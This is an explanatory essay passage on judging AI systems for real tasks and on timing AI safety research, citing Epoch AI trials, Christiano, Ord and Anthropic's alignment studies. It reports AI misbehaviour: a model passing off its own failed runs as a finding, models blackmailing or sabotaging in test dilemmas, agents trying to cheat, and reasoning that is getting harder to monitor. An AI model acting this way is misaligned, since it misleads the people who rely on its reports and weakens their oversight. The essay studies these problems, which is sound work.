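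For two weeks, the factory photographs every tile, then soaks it in dye to reveal any cracks. An engineer trains a network on the first week's photographs and tests it on the second week's. The engineer splits the photographs by week because tiles from the same batch look alike. If the engineer shuffled the photographs before splitting them, the network would be tested on near-copies of tiles it had trained on, and its score would be too high.

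The engineer needs a baseline to compare the network with, such as the inspectors or a program that passes every tile. A cracked tile that reaches a customer costs the factory $20, and a sound tile thrown away costs $1. The inspectors cost $1,000 a week and the network $300.

| Method | Cracked tiles missed (of 200) | Sound tiles rejected (of 9,800) | Tiles judged correctly | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
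| Pass every tile | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | $4,000 |
| Inspectors | 30 | 100 | 98.7% | $1,700 |
| Network | 12 | 294 | 96.9% | $834 |

The network judges the fewest tiles correctly but is by far the cheapest choice. A supplier who advertised "97% accuracy" would tell the manager almost nothing, because a program that ignores the photographs gets 98%.

The network caught 94% of the cracks, but with only 200 cracked tiles the true rate could easily be from 90% to 97%. At 90%, it would miss 20 cracked tiles a week and the cost would rise to $994, still well below the inspectors' $1,700. The manager can therefore go ahead without a larger trial. Keeping the inspectors for another month would still be sensible, because two weeks of tiles won't cover every glaze or change in the lighting.

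Collecting the photographs took two weeks, and training and testing the network took perhaps two days. If the network had missed 90 cracked tiles, the weekly cost would have been $2,394 and the factory would have kept its inspectors. Neither result depends on what anyone expects AI to be able to do in 2036.

### Judging general-purpose models

Many people with a problem like this now describe the task to an existing model and give it a few examples, instead of training a network. This makes the four rules much less useful, because nearly every problem passes them. Current models accept long documents and images, and they have done something similar to almost any office task.

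Ng's one-second rule of 2016 for what AI could automate is also out of date. By METR's measure, models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, yet they can fail at things people do instantly. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude to copy an article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service. Claude clicked the File menu and then reported that nothing had opened, though Ho could see the open menu.

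One good sign that AI can solve a problem today is that someone can easily check the answer. Reasoning models tend to be good at checkable problems because of how companies train them, and checking also makes an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 30% of the time, and running the code shows whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The real figure would be lower if the attempts share some mistakes, as attempts at the same problem usually do. A model that writes a good obituary 30% of the time saves much less work, because someone has to read the drafts to find a good one.

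How easily an answer can be checked is only a rough guide to whether AI can solve a problem, since some checkable problems are still too hard. People who want to know whether a model can do a particular job still need to try it on that job.

### Two tests of AI on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

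In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the AI models' results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because models may meet the easy requirements first. A manager would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted them.

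One mistake shows why such work needs careful checking. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the final write-up could easily have believed it.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether AI can do a task depends partly on whether the employer would accept contractor-level work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main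 findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so an employer shouldn't rely on a model to assess its own trial.

These tests cover a few tasks at one small organisation, and they measure what a model does alone. Most people use AI as a helper and correct it as they go. To find out whether that saves time, researchers need to compare similar tasks done with and without AI.

AI slowed programmers down by 19% in METR's experiment of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have kept AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it was. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still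 thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Newer models have made the 19% figure out of date, but the gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked will probably last longer. People who try an AI tool for a week and feel faster should also record how long their tasks take.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead

Benchmarks are quicker and cheaper than any of these trials, but a good score may not carry over to a particular job. Hong and colleagues give three reasons. Researchers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, without comparing it with human work. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. And AI companies sometimes train their models specifically to score well on the benchmark.

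OpenAI's GDPval was an expensive attempt to avoid such problems, with realistic tasks that hundreds of experts helped build. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on it soon after its release, but Ho saw little sign of this in the economy. He thinks the tasks were still too tidy. A benchmark task comes with everything needed to do it, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is, find the files and ask a colleague which version is current.

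An overall score can also hide differences that matter for one kind of work. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software, 167 to 164. A software firm that looked only at the overall ranking would have chosen the model that scored lower on software, though the gaps are small. The difference was larger in Epoch AI's November test, where two models roughly tied on the index came out 17 points apart.

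Every workplace also has its own rules. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from companies' private code, with tasks such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The top model, Fable 5.1, solved only 38.8%. An older model had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code that models may have seen in training. The comparison is rough because the private benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may be harder.

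Whether AI can do even a single task depends on the standard it has to meet. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest.

### How long an answer lasts

Any of these results may be out of date within months. Six months before that test, the best models had struggled to win Slay the Spire at all. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, 17 points above Fable 5.1's score less than four weeks earlier, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

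AI has also improved quickly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. In 2025, when the index came out, the best AI agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a figure of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. A client who concluded in 2025 that AI could do almost none of this work would have been wrong about one project in six or seven by the following summer, although AI still couldn't match the professional on most projects.

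Cost and speed also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A job that AI could already do, but too slowly to be useful, can become worthwhile through faster speed alone.

A new model doesn't make every earlier judgment obsolete, though. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new model would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it mainly for long or difficult tasks. People whose model already does the job well have little reason to repeat their trials unless the supplier changes or withdraws it. People whose trial failed should record the date and the model, keep the test cases, and run them again when a better model comes out. The second trial takes much less work, because someone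 has already collected the cases and decided what counts as success.

It also helps to record how badly the model failed. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports research that found AI improving broadly across workplace tasks, without sudden shocks. If that is typical, a near miss is a reason to try again soon.

By this point the practical question is turning into a forecast. Ho's February test included three tasks from his own work, and AI failed all of them. He then estimated when it would succeed:

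| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

For the economic model, Ho could use METR's trend. He expected AI to manage software tasks of about a day by the end of 2026, and thought this task would take a person several days. But METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, was already longer than a working day. For the article, he found no trend to extend and relied on what he called "vibes-based forecasting". His trial of what AI could do took under an hour per task and gave clear answers, but his estimates for two years later depended on the same uncertain trends and judgments as other AI forecasts.

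How useful a recent trial of a model is depends on how long the decision takes to carry out. Someone who needs a document translated today can try a model and judge it by the result. A company planning to spend nine months building software around a model's weaknesses can start with a trial, but it also has to consider whether a new model will remove those weaknesses before the software is ready.

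People often confuse what AI can do today with what it will be able to do later. One mistake is to conclude that AI will fail at a task in ten years because it fails now. A hospital that tried GPT-3 on patients' notes in 2020 had good reason not to buy it, but the trial didn't justify telling staff that software would never read those notes.

The opposite mistake is to build on AI now because you expect it to work in ten years. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began building a system to advise on cancer treatment with IBM's Watson, which had recently won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The center spent about $62 million, then shelved the project without using the system to treat patients. It may have been right that computers would eventually be good at advising on treatment, but it needed a system that worked in the 2010s. Testing Watson on past patients' cases could have shown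 how far it was from that.

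## Choosing research now when the next decade is unclear

A research project may take five years, and the AI systems it started with may be obsolete by then. This makes choosing a project harder than choosing a company trial, which can be run again on the next model if it fails. The problem matters especially in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because safety researchers want results that will hold for future systems but can only experiment on present ones.

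### Working on the systems that exist

In November 2016, before the transformer was introduced, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus on the AI methods of the time. He called an AGI "prosaic" if developers could build it by giving familiar learning methods more compute and data, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, which he thought was high enough to make it the field's top priority.

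One of his reasons was that people could start right away. Nobody knew the exact design of a future AGI, but he argued that there is a limit to how much value the work loses as a result. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment. A researcher who works on the most likely design does useful work half the time, so knowing the right design in advance would at most double the value of the work. In general, knowing the design multiplies the value by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. That is reassuring only if *p* is fairly high. If *p* is 5%, knowing the design could make the work 20 times as valuable.

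Christiano also thought that AGI would probably be prosaic if it came soon, and that safety work matters most if AGI arrives early, because few people will have done any by then. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AGI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on the theory of AI safety since the 2000s, thought that prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align and that people first needed to understand intelligence much better. Christiano replied that nobody had strong evidence that alignment was impossible. If it was, he added, finding that evidence would be extremely valuable because it would give developers a reason to agree not to build such systems.

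Christiano's next project is some evidence for his view. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. The method carried over even though Christiano had expected AGI to learn mainly by trial and error, and language models learn first from text. But this is one success picked in hindsight, and the method works only when people can tell which answer is better.

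Google DeepMind published a much longer case for working on present systems nine years after Christiano's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list five assumptions behind the company's plan:

1. Developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which systems gain abilities through learning and search, with more compute, more data and better algorithms.
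2. AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
4. AI that does research could speed up its own development.
5. General abilities will not jump a long way unless inputs such as compute and research effort also grow a lot.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes an "anytime" plan because time may be short: its measures are ones that developers could quickly add to the way they already train models. The paper also assumes that big jumps in ability are unlikely, so its plan covers only abilities that could appear over the next few increases in scale and leaves more distant ones until there is more evidence.

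The assumption about jumps doesn't cover speed in calendar time. For example, the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 doesn't contradict it if the company was only catching up. The assumption covers general ability, so a particular skill could still emerge suddenly.

Shah and colleagues assume that the current AI paradigm will continue. If current methods stop improving, they expect much of their research to lose its relevance, but they also expect most of the danger to go away. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. They consider a replacement unlikely before 2030 because current methods have a large lead in money and expertise, and no rival shows similar promise. An observer of image recognition could have said much the same in 2010, two years before AlexNet outperformed the established methods. The lead is far larger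 now, but a method that later succeeds may not show much promise yet.

Shah and colleagues' decisions about what to postpone also depend on what AI can't do yet. One risk they postponed is goal drift, in which a model learns so much while working on a task that it ends up with different goals from the ones it had after training. They thought models were still far too weak at this kind of learning for that to happen, and mentioned Chollet's grid puzzles as a test of it. But o3 had solved most of the original puzzles four months before they published. Solving puzzles is very different from acquiring new goals, so postponing the risk may still have been right. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who postpones a risk because of a weakness in current models has to keep checking that the weakness is still there.

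### Starting from systems nobody has built

Steinhardt's work on emergence had persuaded him that future AI would often do things that no trend predicted, so in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022) he looked beyond trends for "anchors", things similar enough to future AI to base predictions on. Current systems are the obvious one. Humans are another, since future systems will presumably learn to do things that people do well and current AI does badly. The third is an imaginary perfect optimiser, a system that finds the best possible way to achieve whatever goal it has. The best-known example is Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

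The main argument for such thought experiments is that some dangers may not exist yet in any system, so even careful experiments on present systems would miss them. *More Is Different for AI*, the overview of Steinhardt's series, adds that these dangers could appear too quickly for anyone to wait and fix them afterward.

Steinhardt's own example was an AI agent that does most of its learning on the job, after training. A model can learn from its input much faster than training changes it, so the agent's behaviour might come to depend less on how developers trained it, and this change could be sudden. The problem is close to goal drift, which Shah and colleagues postponed work on three years later. Steinhardt identified the problem early, but his thought experiment didn't provide a way to measure or prevent it.

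Researchers can also use thought experiments to examine safety methods that work now. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) wanted methods that would still work on far more capable systems. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the AI not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of some strategy.

Reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving is a temporary method, because it works only while the model writes down what matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the method has been useful for several years, so being unsatisfactory in the long term is a poor reason to avoid working on a method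 that helps now.

People who study current systems closely can share MIRI's worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Good behaviour may not carry over to later systems as reliably as capabilities do. Developers who have aligned one model may not be able to align a more capable one, particularly if they can no longer tell whether its work is any good.

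Thought experiments leave out nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, so they are compatible with many different predictions. Steinhardt notes that early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. He also doubts that neat ideas such as "goals" will fit real networks well. He thinks people who rely mainly on imagining a perfect optimiser tend to be too pessimistic, because they give too little weight to evidence such as the fact that networks often behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

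In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4 as a guide to future AI, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He thinks most people neglect complex systems. He would accept swapping the weights for current systems and thought experiments, but sees no good case for relying on either five times as much as the other. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, because future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but said that giving numbers reveals strong disagreements that people usually leave unstated. The weights can do that, but they don't help in choosing between two particular projects.

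### How far findings carry over

Steinhardt has doubts about trends, but he thinks well-chosen experiments can reveal a lot about future systems. One of his examples is adversarial images, which researchers alter so slightly that people may not notice, but which cause a network to make serious mistakes. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks changed a great deal over the next nine years, but as far as he knew, every one still had this weakness, and the best partial remedy was still to train on such images.

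He also compares AI research to molecular biology. In the mid-20th century a group of biologists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, though some colleagues thought these were too simple to reveal much about larger organisms. Much of what biologists learned from viruses and bacteria, including how cells switch genes on and off, turned out to apply broadly to humans. A reader replied that those biologists already knew a lot about humans and so knew what to look for. The reader thought AI researchers were more like aliens who had seen only bacteria and might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

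*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined the narrower question of whether training a model in one kind of situation improves its behaviour in another. The experiments used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. The team then trained it further on different sets of examples.

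| Further training | Fragments of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

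The training on advice is the most surprising, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of dilemmas, and the resulting model did best on a broader test of behaviour. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the subject of the conversations can't explain the improvement. The quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal, though the team doesn't fully understand why.

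Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of alignment training at the same company. He wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that did best after many attempts, while Lindsey describes how such attempts commonly turn out. Together they suggest that some alignment findings hold in situations very different from those used in training,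 but that researchers can't assume this and need to test each finding on situations left out of training.

These results are weaker evidence for Steinhardt's claim, because it is about future systems. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The company has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the team has no systematic evidence about what happens as models get more capable. It is encouraging that the findings have held for several new models in about a year, but that is little evidence that they will hold for ten.

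### Methods that depend on today's limits

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers have made the same mistake for 70 years. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more compute overtakes their program. Chess researchers had spent years encoding how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

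He thinks the cause is that researchers treat the compute they have as fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. So researchers choose methods suited to the compute available at the time, even though the price of computing has been one of the easier trends to foresee.

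A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved, to designing the networks, collecting the training data and choosing the labels. Convolutional networks, deep learning's great success with images, had a human-designed structure that built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks wrote that making a network learn this for itself would require many orders of magnitude more computation in training. He thought the right lesson was to count everything a method requires, including the human work.

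The next year, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. Trained on about a million photographs, it did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks. With 300 million, it did slightly better and took less compute to train. This supports Sutton's account of how the balance shifts as resources grow. Brooks was also partly right, because built-in knowledge was the better choice for anyone with only a million photographs, and people still had to assemble the larger dataset.

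Sutton's argument gives safety researchers a reason to be wary of fixing one failure at a time. Training a model on dilemmas that closely resemble a test is a bit like writing chess rules by hand, because both work quickly on the cases someone thought of. But Sutton was concerned with what works best in the long run, and some safety work is meant to help sooner. It would be a mistake to expect such a fix to last, but if millions of people use a model this year, fixing a dangerous fault in it is worthwhile even if next year's model won't need the fix.

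### When to do the work

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on reducing such risks. He called the argument for waiting nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find that the danger came from another kind, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that new tools had made the problem easy to solve. Ord thought research on a specific risk in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

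Ord also gave four reasons to act early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more by finding out sooner. People who acquire skills or influence early have longer to use them. Early work can bring in more money and people, and he thought an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, so adding people at the end won't make up for a late start. He was least sure about this last reason because he didn't know how many years such research needs.

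Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting a direction and building the field, and leave most of the specific research until later. He relied on surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040 or 2050, so he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Many forecasters now expect it sooner. If they are right, Ord's reasoning favours more direct work today, because the danger is closer and easier to see, and new recruits have less time to become useful.

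Ord later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early even if the danger is probably distant. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years, after 100 person-years of safety work, and a 90% chance that it arrives in 20 years, after 5,000. If each 1% increase in the total is equally useful, an extra year of work is 50 times as valuable in the early case. Weighted by probability, that year is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 in the early case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the late one, so the early case accounts for about 85% of its expected value. This assumes that the work is equally relevant in both cases, which favours early work if the danger would otherwise be hard to see.

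The one-tenth figure is a guess, and so is Christiano's estimate that early arrival makes alignment work ten times as valuable. These factors pull in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. He thinks this matters most for how people divide up the work. A single researcher has to choose a project, but a field can have some people preparing for 2028 and others for 2045.

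Some large research teams have recently moved toward near-term work. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how they work. Over the past year it has shifted much of its effort to research that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Models had taken part in real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, and investigators needed to know why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving problems directly and checking the results by experiment.

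Forecasts of AI have been most accurate about a year ahead, so plans meant to produce results in six to 18 months depend less on guesswork than plans for the 2030s. But if every team plans this way and safety turns out to need a deep theory of neural networks, nobody will have done the early work that the theory must build on.

### Whether to wait for better tools

One reason to wait is that we can't see far ahead, and another is that our tools may improve. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out a simple version of this choice in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They considered someone who has a fixed budget for a computer and a long calculation to run on it. They used a version of Moore's law in which the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation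 is long enough, the person may finish sooner by waiting and buying a faster machine.

Let *W* be the number of months the calculation would take on today's computer, and *T* the number of months it takes for speed to double. Someone who waits *t* months before buying will finish after

*t* + *W* · 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Each month of waiting adds one month to the first term. It also shortens the calculation, at first by *W* × ln 2/*T* months. Waiting helps if that saving is more than one month, which is true when

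*W* > *T*/ln 2, or about 1.44*T*

With a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is 26 months. The savings shrink as the wait goes on, and the best time to buy is when another month of waiting would save exactly one month. At that point the calculation takes 1.44*T* months on the new computer, so

*W* · 2^(−*t*/*T*) = *T*/ln 2, which gives *t* = *T* · log₂(*W* ln 2/*T*)

For a calculation of 60 months, the best wait is 18 × log₂(2.31), or about 22 months. The new computer then takes 26 months, so the work finishes after about 48 months instead of 60. The chemist Daan Frenkel derived the same threshold in *Simulations* (2012) and concluded that it makes no sense to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

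The answer depends on the rate of improvement as well as on what computers can do now. Here is the same 60-month calculation with different doubling times:

| Speed doubles every | Best wait | Work finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 12 months | 22 months | 39 months |
| 18 months | 22 months | 48 months |
| 36 months | 7 months | 59 months |
| 48 months | none | 60 months |

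Today's computer is the same in every row, so someone couldn't decide whether to wait by studying that computer without knowing how fast computers were improving. The past trend may not be enough either. Frenkel warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped at the start of the 22-month wait and the group still waited, it would finish after 82 months. Brooks wrote that some chip designers saw the doubling time for a single chip going from one year to 20. At that rate, waiting would make sense only for calculations that take longer than about 29 years.

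Research differs from this example in ways that mostly favour starting now. Gottbrath and colleagues assume that people buy one computer and keep it until the end. If people could move the work to a faster machine whenever one appeared, without expense or delay, they should start at once, and the 60-month calculation would take about 31 months. Researchers can often make a similar switch by adopting a new AI model halfway through a project. They may still prefer to wait if the early months would be expensive and achieve little.

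Researchers also learn from the work itself. Frenkel notes that someone in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly well how large a simulation people could run in 2012, but could not have predicted the methods people would invent for studying rare events, some of which saved more time than faster computers did. *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), which describes a project that used a purpose-built computer to study stars, cites the 26-month rule and notes that processors had become four times as fast since the team finished its machine. But that machine had made the project's method possible.

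The rule finds the earliest finishing date, but that date may fall after the deadline. A safety method that is ready after 48 months is too late for a system released after 36. Then neither starting now nor waiting solves the whole problem in time, so the researchers need a smaller project that they can finish before the release.

### Leaving the work to AI

AI research agents make the case for waiting much stronger, because they could improve faster than computers and could do the research themselves. In the best test so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. Researchers already know how to measure these behaviours, which include deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent searched the literature,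 proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods.

The agents' best methods beat the people's. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect one, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic cautions that the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The agents' best method for deception also did just 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference than the one between the averages.

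The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. That is a modest increase, since GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 methods in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

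Someone could apply the wait-or-start rule to such results. If AI halved the time needed for a project every six months, a project that takes two years now would finish earliest if it started in about nine months, and it would be done about 17 months from now. Waiting may be sensible for research on failures like these ten. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, which is what Sutton would expect of a method that can search through many more possibilities than a person can.

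Yet the agents depended heavily on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which they refined over many attempts. People had also built the benchmarks that showed the agents whether they were making progress. If safety researchers had decided in 2020 to wait for AI, the agents would have had much less to work with. One useful project for people now is therefore measuring failures that have no benchmark yet. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have one.

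Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because research on them is safer to automate. Other alignment problems are much harder to check, such as how to supervise an AI that is better at the task than its supervisors, or find information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. An AI doing this research could make mistakes or cheat without anyone noticing. Even in the study of measurable failures, a monitoring program found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. It probably caught most of them, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

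Shah and colleagues expect AI eventually to do most safety research, with each generation of models helping to align the next. They think this works only if the first models are already aligned and try to do the research well. Monitoring and restrictions might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they would not make it do good research, and people might not be able to tell if it was sabotaging the work. Shah and colleagues also expect AI to speed up safety research and the development of new abilities by similar amounts in the near future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They can't predict which will speed up more after that. If the development of new abilities does, people who left safety research for AI to finish later would have less time for it than they had planned.
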